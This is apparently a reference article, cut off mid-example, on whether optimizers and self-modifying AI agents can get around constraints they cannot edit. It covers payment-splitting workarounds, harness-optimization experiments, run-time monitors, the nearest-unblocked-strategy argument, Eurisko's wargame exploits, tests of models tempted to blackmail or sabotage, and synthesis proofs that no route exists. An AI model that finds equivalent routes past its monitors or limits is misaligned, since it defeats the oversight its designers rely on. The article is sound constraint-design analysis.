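# Can an optimizer get around constraints it is forbidden to edit?

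## What freezing part of a system does and does not settle

Engineers often let one computer process redesign another, as when an evolutionary algorithm evolves better circuit layouts or an AI agent rewrites the software that runs it. The designer usually freezes part of the system, such as a reward function, a test suite or a table of permissions, and lets the process change the rest. Many designers hope the frozen part will keep some unwanted behavior out of the finished system. Whether it does depends on what the process can build around that part.

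In an invented example, a firm uses a program to pay suppliers' invoices. The treasurer wants a person to review large payments, so she forbids the program to make any transfer above $1,000. The program cannot edit this rule. When an invoice for $2,000 arrives, the program sends the supplier $1,000 twice. Both transfers comply with the rule, which is unchanged, but $2,000 has left the account without anyone reviewing it. No programmer thought of splitting the payment. A search process found this method overnight by trying changes to the program's code and keeping the versions that settled more invoices. Researchers have measured AI agents in similar cases.

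### Terms

The overnight search is an *optimizer*, any process that searches for systems that score well on an objective. Evolution, reinforcement learning and an AI agent rewriting code are all optimizers. The *frozen part* is the component the optimizer may not edit, in this case the $1,000 rule. The *search space* is every system the optimizer can still produce while the frozen part stays unchanged. Here it includes every version of the payment program that code edits can reach, even those that make two transfers for one invoice.

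A *structural constraint* is a rule about what a system is made of: its code, components, connections or permissions. A *behavioral constraint* is a rule about what a system does. The treasurer wanted a behavioral constraint, "no supplier receives more than $1,000 in a day without a person's approval," but wrote a structural one, "the program has no permission to make a transfer above $1,000."

Two designs have *functional equivalence* when they produce the same behavior by different means. For example, one transfer of $2,000 and two of $1,000 leave the same balances in the same accounts. Whether two designs are equivalent depends on how the behavior is described. These transfers are equivalent if the description covers only the final balances, but not if it includes the number of transfers. An *equivalent route* is a permitted design that produces the behavior a constraint was meant to exclude.

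### The test

Whether a freeze limits behavior is a question with an exact form. Let F be the frozen part, S the search space (everything the optimizer can build around F), and B the set of excluded behaviors. For each design s in S, write beh(F, s) for everything that F and s together might do, over all the situations the system could meet. The freeze is *binding* when

beh(F, s) ∩ B = ∅ for every s in S.

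In words: no design available to the optimizer makes the whole system behave in a way that belongs to B.

Whether a freeze binds depends heavily on B. The treasurer's rule binds if B contains only single transfers above $1,000, but not if B contains unapproved payments totaling more than $1,000 to one supplier in a day. One design that gets around the rule is enough to show that it doesn't bind. Proving that a freeze does bind is harder, because the proof has to cover all of S. That is easy in a small enough domain. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that if a tic-tac-toe player is forbidden to take the center square, anyone can check the remaining squares and confirm that none of them works strategically almost like the center. But nobody can run that check over every program that a code-writing optimizer might produce.

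The search space S can also grow. A freeze that binds over one search space binds over any smaller one inside it, but may not bind over a larger one. Suppose the bank accepts only one transfer a day from the firm's account, so the treasurer's rule works as she intended. If somebody later connects the program to the firm's payment card, the program can settle a $2,000 invoice in one day with a $1,000 transfer and a $1,000 card charge, without any change to the rule file. Freezing more of the system shrinks S, which can only help the constraint bind. But it also removes useful designs, and a designer who freezes everything gets a binding constraint and no improvement.

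A freeze also has a duration. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes a system's rules from the mechanisms that modify them and the criteria that decide which modifications survive. In the payment firm, these would be the program's code, the overnight search and the count of settled invoices. Koch argues that some criterion must stay fixed during any one evaluation, though a later episode can revise it, so a treasurer who lets next month's search edit this month's rule has frozen it for a month. Koch also observes that the label "self-modification" depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The search modifies the payment program from outside, but the program and the search together modify themselves. The test above gives the same result wherever the boundary is drawn, provided that F and S correctly record what the optimizer can and cannot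 change.

### Editing the rule, having a route, taking the route

People who ask whether a rule will hold tend to conflate three questions: whether the optimizer can edit F, whether S contains an equivalent route, and whether the search will find and prefer that route. Write-protecting a file settles only the first.

In the original story, the optimizer cannot edit the rule, a way around it exists, and the search finds it. Small changes to the story can change which of these are true. In the version where the bank accepts one transfer a day and there is no payment card, no permitted program can move $2,000 in a day. If the limit is in a settings file that the search is free to change, the optimizer replaces 1,000 with 2,000 and sends a single transfer, rewriting the rule because there is no way around it.

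Suppose the write protection is restored and the bank accepts any number of transfers for a fee. The objective awards 50 points for a settled invoice and deducts 15 points for each transfer. Splitting a $2,000 invoice into two transfers scores 50 − 2 × 15 = 20 points, while leaving it unpaid scores 0, so the search selects splitting. If the deduction rises to 30 points, splitting scores −10 and the search rejects it, although it is still possible. The firm would be unwise to rely on this, because only the bank's fee now prevents splitting. If the fee later falls to 20 points, splitting scores 10 and the search selects it again, even though neither the rule nor anyone's permissions have changed.

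An optimizer may also fail to find a way around a constraint even when one exists. A search that makes a hundred random edits may never try a second call to the transfer function. A longer search is more likely to try one, and so is an optimizer that can read the code and reason about it.

A search blocked at one design is likely to find a similar one, because whatever made the blocked design score well often makes its neighbors score well too. *Nearest unblocked strategy* builds its argument on this and gives three conditions under which it applies: some search is under way, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbors of the blocked option, and the designers have not fully specified what they value. A chess engine avoids the problem, even though chess is complex, because the rules define exactly which final positions count as wins. An early, bad chess program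 might not avoid it. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, banning that move could well lead it to move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

The entry's practical evidence comes from human behavior. After a law bans a profitable scheme, a similar one that barely complies often replaces it. But the entry acknowledges that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms. The argument gives a designer reason to look for similar workarounds, but it doesn't establish how often a particular search will find one.

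### Why designers face this now

Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of a machine that improves itself to I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1965, Good described machines that could design better machines. In 2008, Yudkowsky used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that applies its intelligence to the machinery producing that intelligence. The term now also covers a model that improves its own training pipeline or the software around it.

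Much of the current work is on that software. A language model becomes an agent through its *harness*, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around it. *RRSI* (2026) describes the usual way to optimize a harness while the model's weights stay fixed. The current harness runs on a set of tasks, and a language model reads a summary of the results and proposes new harnesses. These run on the same tasks, and the best becomes the starting point for the next round. *RRSI* calls the search space "unusually expressive," which is fair because a harness can contain arbitrary code. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent cannot edit the base model or a thin interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run, but it edits all the other source code that runs it.

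In August 2026, Karten, Zhang and Thomas released one such agent, described in *Prime Agent*. It is an open-source coding agent that can create, update and delete its own prompts, skills, memory and sub-agents as it works. Such agents are not yet the norm. Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, note that mainstream coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex still rely on fixed execution policies chosen by their developers. Their own system lets an agent write its execution policies, but a verifier must first prove that each one satisfies specified rules. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but no demonstration of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The question of what a freeze settles already arises with much simpler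 optimizers, such as the payment firm's crude overnight search.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, write the harness search as a formula that closely fits the test. The optimizer picks the allowed harness h with the highest expected score. A read-only verifier assigns the score, the model's parameters stay frozen, average token use must stay under a budget, and each new harness must pass an acceptance gate. The gate checks that the modified code runs and that performance has not dropped on tasks reserved for validation. So the allowed harnesses are S, while the model, the verifier and the gate belong to F. The formula has no term for B. Apart from the token budget, it excludes only harnesses that fail the gate, and a harness can pass the gate and still do something its designer would have forbidden.

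In their experiments on bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects, the starting harness stopped the agent after 12 turns, but this limit was in a file the optimizer could edit. An optimizer free to rewrite the whole harness raised it to 28. The share of held-out tasks solved (tasks kept from the optimizer and used only to check the result) rose from 5.0% to 42.5%, and token use per task rose nearly fourfold, to about 452,000. Because the optimizer could edit the turn limit, it could not be relied on to contain token use. In a separate run, the optimizer changed one module at a time under the gate and a cap of 110,000 tokens. It proposed a limit of 18 turns, and the gate rejected the change because validation accuracy fell and token use exceeded the cap. The two runs differed in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the cap.

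The same experiments show that freezing a rule can matter only if the rule actually constrains the system. One optimizer could write only a text file of rules for the agent, and the file's first rule forbade finishing with an empty or untested change. The agent did so anyway in 30% of runs on one set of 20 tasks, compared with 15% without the file. Code that blocked such exits brought the figure to zero. When Shah and Kathrotia moved that harness unchanged to a stronger model, one run in 20 still ended unverified because the blocking code made an exception for the agent's last turn. This was a single run, and no optimizer was searching for the gap, but it is a small example of an equivalent route, in which the agent reached the forbidden exit without any change to the blocking code.

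In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit an unusually large part of themselves. The agents can change their prompts, tools, memory and control flow, and also the procedure by which they modify themselves. Since all of this is Python code, they could in principle build any program a computer can run. They cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the method of choosing which agents produce successors. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent gaming and to keep runs comparable. They also point out that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware, execution environment and objective.

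The table lists the parts that designers most often freeze.

| Frozen part | What designers want to prevent |
|---|---|
| Evaluator (the code, tests or judge that scores a system) | Higher scores from weakened tests or altered grades instead of better work |
| Task data | Easier tasks in place of hard ones; scores that nobody can compare across runs |
| Underlying model | A change in the model's weights passing for a better harness |
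| Permissions | A new version granting itself wider access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had |
| Reward function | Reward tampering: raising measured reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the task |

Which parts to freeze depends on the task. In one of the *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, so the reward function must be editable, and a fixed score measures how well the trained robot moves. Shah and Kathrotia are stricter about harnesses, which in their view must never control their own permissions, grading or logs.

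Some of these freezes do not need to bind in the sense of the test. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the model, the evaluator and the benchmark protocol fixed to tell whether gains come from the harness, and for that purpose they only need to stay the same. An evaluator that has to keep out worthless solutions must stay unedited and also give a low score to every worthless solution in S.

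## Writing the constraint: a rule about structure or a rule about behavior

The treasurer in the payment example wanted a behavioral rule but wrote a structural one. Structural rules are usually easy to check before a program runs, but they allow some unwanted behavior and reject some harmless designs. A behavioral rule describes what the designer cares about, but no tool can check it in advance for every possible program.

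### Rules about structure

Suppose the payment program can reach the bank only through one function, which refuses any amount above $1,000. To check a new version, a tool lists every function the code calls and rejects the version if any other function connects to the bank. The tool doesn't have to predict what the program will do with any particular invoice. If the programming language fixes all calls before the program starts, the check takes seconds and always gives the right answer.

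The same tool accepts a version that calls the permitted function twice for one invoice. It rejects a version with a second connection that only reads the account balance, although this moves no money. The treasurer could tighten the rule by allowing one call a night. That would stop the program from splitting an invoice within one night, but it would also stop it from paying two suppliers on the same night.

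Another structural rule keeps each new version close to one that a person has reviewed, say by limiting the optimizer to fifty changed lines. This rule makes sense only if similar code behaves similarly. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Harmony Harness*. They used an evolutionary search to improve agent harnesses for writing web applications, and scored each harness on whether its applications worked and resisted attack. They then collected 137 variants and computed how much the code differed between each pair, combining differences in short sequences of symbols, whole lines and the structure of the parsed code.

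Only 31 of the variants had scores, which gives 465 pairs. Across these pairs, the correlation between code distance and score distance was 0.030, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some pairs that the code measure treated as identical were up to 0.9 apart on a plane whose two axes are scores from 0 to 1. In these runs, a limit on code distance would have given almost no indication of how far the scores could move. This is partly because rewording a long prompt changes a lot of text and may change nothing else. Much of a harness's behavior is also determined only while it runs. One harness planned seven differently shaped workflows for 28 tasks, and the code measure counted it as a single program.

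Yu and colleagues note several caveats. The 31 scored variants are a biased subset, because they survived long enough for the search to evaluate them. The analysis has no confidence intervals and no comparison with chance. The measure also does not detect when two differently worded programs carry out the same idea. Scores summarize behavior only roughly, because two harnesses can earn the same score through different actions, and one perfect score in this project was an artifact. The result is a good reason not to treat code distance as a measure of behavioral distance, but it doesn't show that small edits are as risky as large ones.

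### Rules about behavior and Rice's theorem

The treasurer could instead write "no supplier receives more than $1,000 in a day without a person's approval," and ask for a tool that rejects every program able to violate this. A theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 rules out a fully general tool of this kind. Let φₚ be the function that program p computes, which is undefined on any input where p runs forever. Let C be any set containing some but not all computable functions. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program p whether φₚ belongs to C.

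The theorem covers nontrivial properties, which some programs have and others don't, that depend only on what a program computes. Two programs that compute the same function must either both have such a property or both lack it. "Has fewer than 500 lines" describes a program's text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and a tool can check it by counting the lines.

The payment rule shows why the theorem holds, if payments count as the program's output. Suppose the treasurer's tool existed. For any program P and input x, we could write a new program Q that first runs P on x in an environment with no connection to the bank, and then pays a supplier $2,000 without approval. Q violates the rule if P finishes, and otherwise never reaches the payment. Checking Q with the tool would therefore tell us whether P finishes on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every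 P and x, so the tool cannot exist. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could work through all their possible states, but ordinary programs have far too many for this to be practical.

The theorem rules out one procedure that is always right about all programs, but a designer can still restrict the language in which the optimizer writes. If a payment program may only be a list of at most ten transfers with fixed amounts and dates, a tool can add up what each supplier would receive in a day and always be correct. However, the optimizer can then no longer write programs that read an invoice and act on its contents.

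A designer can also keep the general language and require a proof for each program. In proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is a routine computation, even though no algorithm can find one for every program that obeys the rule. The firm will have to reject some harmless programs because they arrive without a proof. For restricted sets of designs, a tool can sometimes prove that no equivalent route exists, as the next section describes.

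Finally, the firm can run the program without knowing in advance what it will do, and stop it just before it violates the rule.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules this last approach can enforce. His monitor observes each step that a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would violate the rule. It knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Write ok(σ) when the monitor accepts an execution σ, the sequence of steps in one run. A rule enforceable in this way must satisfy three conditions:

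- The program obeys the rule exactly when ok(σ) holds for each of its executions, taken one at a time.
- If ok fails for a partial execution, it fails for every longer execution that begins the same way.
- If ok fails for an execution, it already fails after some finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind *safety properties*. Informally, they require that some definite bad thing never happens. The second condition is needed because a program can stop at any point. A monitor cannot exactly enforce a rule that allows an overdraft as long as a deposit follows, because the program might halt before making the deposit. The monitor has to forbid the overdraft itself.

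Schneider's examples include "Never send a message after reading a file." This is a safety property, and the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file yet. "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because a program that hasn't paid today might still pay tomorrow. Rules about leaking information fail the first condition. Whether the timing of payments reveals a secret depends on how the timing would have differed with a different secret, and a single run doesn't contain that information. A monitor can prevent some leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the one about files and messages, but it will also block messages that leak nothing.

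Some safety properties also can't be enforced by a monitor that can only halt the program. "Pay every approved invoice within 30 days" is violated at a definite moment, but the deadline still passes if the program is halted. Later researchers showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class. In the payment firm, such a monitor might pay the invoice itself on day 29.

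Schneider also lists what the monitor needs in practice. It must see every relevant step, it must be able to halt the program, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor's memory or rules. Write-protecting the monitor meets only the last requirement.

### Three versions of the payment rule

The treasurer can write the rule in three ways. The first forbids the program to make any single transfer above $1,000. The second forbids it to send more than $1,000 a day to any one account. Under the third, no supplier may receive more than $1,000 of the firm's money in a day, through any account, card or software agent. Payments that a person has approved go through separately and are exempt from all three.

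The table shows how much money reaches a supplier without approval when the program tries to settle a $2,000 invoice. It assumes that the monitor sees everything it needs to apply its version of the rule and can stop any payment the rule forbids.

| Method of payment | Cap per transfer | Daily cap per payee | Cap on total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer of $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Two transfers of $1,000 to the same account | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
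| $1,000 to each of the supplier's two accounts | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| A $1,000 transfer, and a $1,000 card charge by another agent | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 today and $1,000 tomorrow | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **What the monitor must observe** | The amount of the next transfer | That amount, the receiving account and the day's running total for it | Every account, card and agent that can spend the firm's money, and who owns each receiving account |

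All three versions are safety properties, so Schneider's theorem rules out none of them. They differ in what the monitor has to see and control. The cap per transfer needs no memory. For a firm with 200 payees, the daily cap needs 200 running totals that reset at midnight. The cap on total effect depends on facts that may never pass through the payment program, such as whether two accounts belong to the same supplier.

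It also requires control over other agents. Suppose the monitor can halt only the payment program. If the other agent charges the card first and the monitor learns of it, the monitor can block the $1,000 transfer that would follow. If the transfer comes first, the monitor can't stop the card charge. To enforce this version, the firm needs a checkpoint that every payment must pass through, whichever agent makes it.

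The broader caps are not stricter in every case. If the firm moves $5,000 from its checking account to its savings account, the first two versions block a harmless transfer, while the third allows it because no supplier receives anything. But if a supplier sends two unrelated invoices for $600 on the same day, the first version allows both payments, while the other two block the second payment.

The last method of payment works under every version of the rule. A program that follows even the third version can send one supplier $5,000 without review by spreading the payments over five working days. The monitor is working correctly, because the rule limits only what a supplier receives in a day. If the treasurer wants a person to see every large invoice, she needs another rule.

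### Patching the rule after each violation

Designers often write constraints this way, adding a rule each time they discover a violation. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this patching will not end under the conditions from the previous section (a search, a domain too rich to list, and an incomplete statement of what the designers value). He imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on any list. When the programmers penalize all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to run advertisements for heroin.

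In general, the AI's objective Uᵢ in round i favors some option Xᵢ that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, and the new objective Uᵢ₊₁ leads to acceptable behavior for a while. Then the AI becomes able to consider more options, and the best of them, Xᵢ₊₁, differs from Xᵢ just enough to escape the penalty. By the earlier test, each penalty was binding over the old search space but not over the larger one. Good behavior right after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch will last.

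According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, people underestimate the problem because ordinary words hide how complicated a category is. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very irregular boundary that a handful of labeled examples won't convey. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of this, but he considers any system that maximizes an explicit objective minus a few improvised penalties "totally doomed" and expects reasonable developers to work on other designs. On that view, the argument counts mainly against explicit objectives, and a designer who uses one anyway still has the problem.

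Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes a program that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb in several fields. One task was to design a fleet for Trillion Credit Squadron, a space wargame with more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. It also had a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle would in effect start again. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament.

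The directors changed the rules to remove these advantages. *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of the changes, proposed dropping repairs from tournament play. It also proposed a more specific ban on robots, because many players were using robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots. Eurisko then designed a fleet for the new rules, mostly very fast ships with no armor, and won again in 1982. The new rules had opened other loopholes. One involved a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. In a popular version of the story, the organizers threatened to abolish the tournament if Eurisko won a third time. Lenat, writing before the 1983 contest, mentions no such threat and looks forward to redesigning the fleet.

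The case supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. The directors blocked the exploits they had seen, and the search found others. But the second winning fleet used fast unarmored ships instead of slow armored ones, so it was not a close variant of the first. Eurisko did carry over a rule of thumb it had learned in 1981, which favored nearly extreme designs. A designer who looks only for close variants of a blocked exploit could miss the next one.

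Eurisko also had a lot of help from Lenat, who reviewed its results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleted bad rules, rewarded good ones, and credited himself with 60% of the win. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* includes the view that even this split probably overstates the program's share. Lenat's help matters for the history of AI, but less for the designers of constraints, because a person and a program searching together are also an optimizer, and the tournament's rules had to hold against the pair.

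### Learning the general rule from examples

Stuart Armstrong proposes in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an optimizer might learn what its designer means from the patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the growing list of patches as examples and infer a general rule against breaking vases. He hopes that an AI could generalize much further, inferring from "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of patches is rich enough for this, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

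One commenter is more hopeful, arguing that trained neural networks tend to settle on simple rules that fit their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another replies that this helps only when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may fit the evidence better than any rule they had in mind. The writer of a later comment, apparently Armstrong, no longer really agrees with the post but does not explain why.

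Experiments at the AI company Anthropic partly test the proposal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop language models from misbehaving in staged scenarios that tempted them to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the average rate of misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the training answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

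But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits that covered a wider range of situations. The best results on those audits came from a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as it did with about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step that rewrote the advice to fit the company's written principles for Claude, misbehavior on the test rose to 19%.

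The results are mixed for Armstrong's proposal. Many correct examples taught the model surprisingly little, even about similar cases. Answers that gave reasons taught it much more. This somewhat supports the hope that a model can learn a general rule from particular cases if the cases come with explanations. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons on the broader audit results, because the advice dataset also put the assistant in a different role. The datasets also show an assistant behaving well, whereas Armstrong's patches are prohibitions.

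The same examples can also teach different rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before further training on examples. Models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. So a designer who supplies only patches leaves part of the rule to whatever the model learned earlier.

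None of this training produces a binding constraint, because it changes how often a model takes a forbidden route without removing that route from the search space. Kutasov and colleagues state that they cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover, even for a later model that scored 0% on the original test.

### Banned lists and allowed lists

*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends that the designer allow only strategies that someone has approved, rather than everything outside some banned categories. If somebody then connects a payment card to the program, the program isn't allowed to use it until the treasurer approves it, whereas a list of bans would permit its use until she thought of forbidding it.

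A banned list also requires more knowledge of the system. Schneider notes that to enforce the rule against sending messages after reading a file, a designer has to identify every way the program could send a message, and some may be deep inside the system. With an allowed list, the designer has to understand the listed operations and make sure the program can't use any others.

An allowed list can cap losses. If the program may pay only 20 approved accounts, and each can receive at most $1,000 a day, it can send out at most $20,000 a day without approval, whatever the optimizer does to its code. If the treasurer instead bans 20 suspicious accounts, the program could send all the firm's money to an account that isn't banned. With an allowed list, however, each new supplier has to wait for payment until someone adds its account. Allowed lists also exclude good ideas that nobody has had yet.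 A tournament that accepted only approved ship designs would have kept out Eurisko's fleets and every other original fleet.

Before relying on an allowed list, the treasurer has to check what its operations can do together as well as separately. The original program split its payment entirely through permitted transfers, and the $20,000 limit holds only because the rule caps each account's daily total. One broad entry can also make the whole list useless. If the program may run any command on the office computer, it can log in to the bank's website and pay anyone.

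## Using program synthesis to check whether an equivalent route exists

Before the treasurer relies on a list of allowed operations, she needs to know what a program could do by combining them. *Program synthesis*, the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do, can help her find out. She can describe the behavior she wants to exclude and have a synthesizer try to produce it from the allowed operations. Any program it returns is an equivalent route. If the synthesizer instead proves that no such program exists, the allowed operations can't be combined to get around the constraint.

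### Syntax-guided synthesis

A problem in *syntax-guided synthesis* has two parts. A grammar G lists the building blocks and the rules for combining them, and so defines a set of programs L(G), which is usually infinite. A formula ψ describes the required behavior. The problem is *realizable* if

there is a program e in L(G) such that ψ(e, x) is true for every input x,

and *unrealizable* if there is no such program.

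Engineers normally use ψ to describe behavior they want. To check a ban, the designer uses it to describe the excluded behavior instead. The grammar is then the structural constraint, L(G) is the search space S from the earlier test, and ψ defines the excluded set B. A run that ends without finding a program or proving that none exists is inconclusive.

A badly written ψ can make the proof useless. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) gives a specification that no real number can meet when the input is 2, and the solver CVC5 reports it as unrealizable. Suppose the treasurer asks for a program that sends a supplier $2,000 without approval every day of the year, but the bank is closed on Sundays. No program can do this under any rule, so she learns nothing about her own rule from the proof. A simple check is to run the synthesizer again without the ban. If the problem is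 still unrealizable, something other than the ban excludes the behavior.

The words "for every input" can also mislead. A program that overpays one invoice and pays the rest correctly doesn't satisfy "overpays on every invoice," so a proof that no program meets that specification would not rule it out. If the treasurer wants to rule out even one overpayment, she should let the synthesizer choose the invoice as well as the program.

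### The maximum of two numbers

Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, work through a small example. The task is to compute the larger of two whole numbers x and y. The specification is

f(x, y) ≥ x, and f(x, y) ≥ y, and either f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y.

If the grammar contains addition, comparisons, if-then-else, x, y, 0 and 1, solvers easily find "if x > y then x, else y."

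Now suppose a designer wants to prevent programs from computing the maximum, and bans if-then-else and the comparisons that go with it. Only addition, x, y, 0 and 1 remain. There are still infinitely many programs, such as x + x + y + 1, but each is equal to ax + by + c, where a, b and c count how often x, y and 1 appear. Four inputs are enough to refute them all:

- At (0, 0) the maximum is 0, so c = 0.
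- At (1, 0) it is 1, so a + c = 1 and therefore a = 1.
- At (0, 1) it is 1, so b + c = 1 and therefore b = 1.
- At (1, 1) it is 1, but a + b + c = 2.

The optimizer therefore cannot get around the ban. Showing this requires all four inputs, because for any three of them, some program gets all three right. For example, x + y is correct on the first three, and the constant 1 on the last three.

Later, somebody adds subtraction, absolute value and halving to the language. None of these is a conditional, but now

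max(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|) / 2.

For 3 and 7 this gives (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. The formula works because the sum of two numbers plus the difference between them is twice the larger one. The ban on conditionals still applies, but it no longer prevents anything the designer cared about.

Any two of the new operations would have been harmless. The table assumes that halving is exact, so that half of 1 is 0.5.

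| Operations added | Can a program compute the maximum? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction and halving | No | Every program still has the form ax + by + c, with negative or fractional coefficients allowed, so the same four inputs refute it |
| Absolute value and halving | No | Without subtraction, no value is negative on the four inputs, so absolute value changes nothing there |
| Subtraction and absolute value | No | Absolute value never changes whether a number is odd or even, so a program's four outputs have an even sum, as they do for ax + by + c; the correct outputs add up to 3 |
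| All three | Yes | (x + y + \|x − y\|) / 2 |

A reviewer could test three new operations in every possible pair, find no problem, and approve all three. A ban's effect depends on everything left in the language, so the designer has to recheck the whole language after each addition.

In a general-purpose language, a ban on one construct rarely limits what programs can compute. A Python programmer who is forbidden to write "if" can instead write a "while" loop that runs at most once.

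### How a tool proves that no route exists

The argument about the maximum depended on noticing that every program is linear. Hu and colleagues built a tool, Nope, that can reach the same conclusion without this insight. It uses *counterexample-guided synthesis*, in which a synthesizer proposes a program that is correct on a few inputs and a verifier looks for another input on which the program fails. The synthesizer then tries again with the new input included.

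In the example, the list begins with (0, 1). The synthesizer might propose x + 1, which correctly gives 1. The verifier could then return (0, 0), where x + 1 gives 1 instead of 0. By the fourth round the list contains four inputs, and no program in the grammar gets them all right. No program in the grammar can therefore solve the original problem, because a program that was correct on every input would also be correct on these four.

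The hard step is proving that none of the infinitely many programs fits the list. Hu and colleagues turn the grammar into a single program that builds an expression by arbitrarily picking x, y, 0, 1 or a sum of two further expressions at each step. The program evaluates the expression on all four inputs at once, so the same choices apply to each. Its last line asserts that at least one of the four answers is wrong.

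Every expression in the grammar corresponds to one possible run of this program. If a run violated the assertion, its choices would give an expression that is correct on all four inputs. Finding out whether any run can do so is what software engineers call a *reachability* problem, and they already have tools for it. One of these tools, SeaHorn, showed in half a second that no run can violate the assertion in the maximum example.

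No tool can always decide whether a synthesis problem is realizable, for reasons related to Rice's theorem. Hu and colleagues therefore measured how often Nope succeeds. They took solvable problems in integer arithmetic and restricted the grammars, for example by allowing one fewer conditional than the known solution needed. The 132 resulting problems are therefore a reasonable stand-in for bans on components. Nope proved 59 of them unrealizable, in about 16 seconds on average, while the existing solvers proved none.

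Nope succeeded on all 45 problems that withheld certain constants, but on only one of the 30 that limited the number of additions, mostly because those grammars were much larger. It needed at most nine inputs whenever it succeeded, and its running time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. On a problem about the maximum of four numbers, it had collected 17 inputs when it ran out of time. All of these programs are far smaller than an AI agent's harness.

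*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure for linear integer arithmetic, with or without conditionals. It always correctly determines whether the grammar contains a program that meets the specification on a given finite list of inputs. It does this by working out exactly which outputs the grammar can produce. For example, suppose a program can only start from 0 and add 3x any number of times. When x is 1, its possible outputs are 0, 3, 6 and so on, so it cannot compute 2x + 2, which equals 4. The paper's tool, Nay, proved 70 of the 132 problems unrealizable, including 11 that Nope could not.

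Sometimes no finite list of inputs is enough to prove that no program works. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (Nagy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a language whose programs are lookup tables, such as "if y is 5, set x to 5; if y is 3, set x to 3; otherwise set x to 2." No program in this language copies y into x for every y, because a finite table has only finitely many answers. But for any finite list of inputs, some table gives the right answer on all of them, so Nope and Nay would have to keep adding inputs forever.

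### Proofs about every program at once

Kim, D'Antoni and Reps (2023), in *Unrealizability Logic*, developed a way to write proofs about a whole set of programs. The basic statement is

{P} S {Q},

which means that if any program in S starts in a situation where P is true and then finishes, Q is true at the end. This is close to the test for a binding constraint. The designer lets P describe the situations the system could meet, and lets Q say that the excluded result has not occurred. A proof then rules out even one bad outcome from one program, as long as the excluded behavior shows in the final state.

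In one example, a program starts with a multiple of 6 and may add either 2 or 3 any number of times, but it may not mix the two. The excluded result is a number one greater than a multiple of 6, such as 7.

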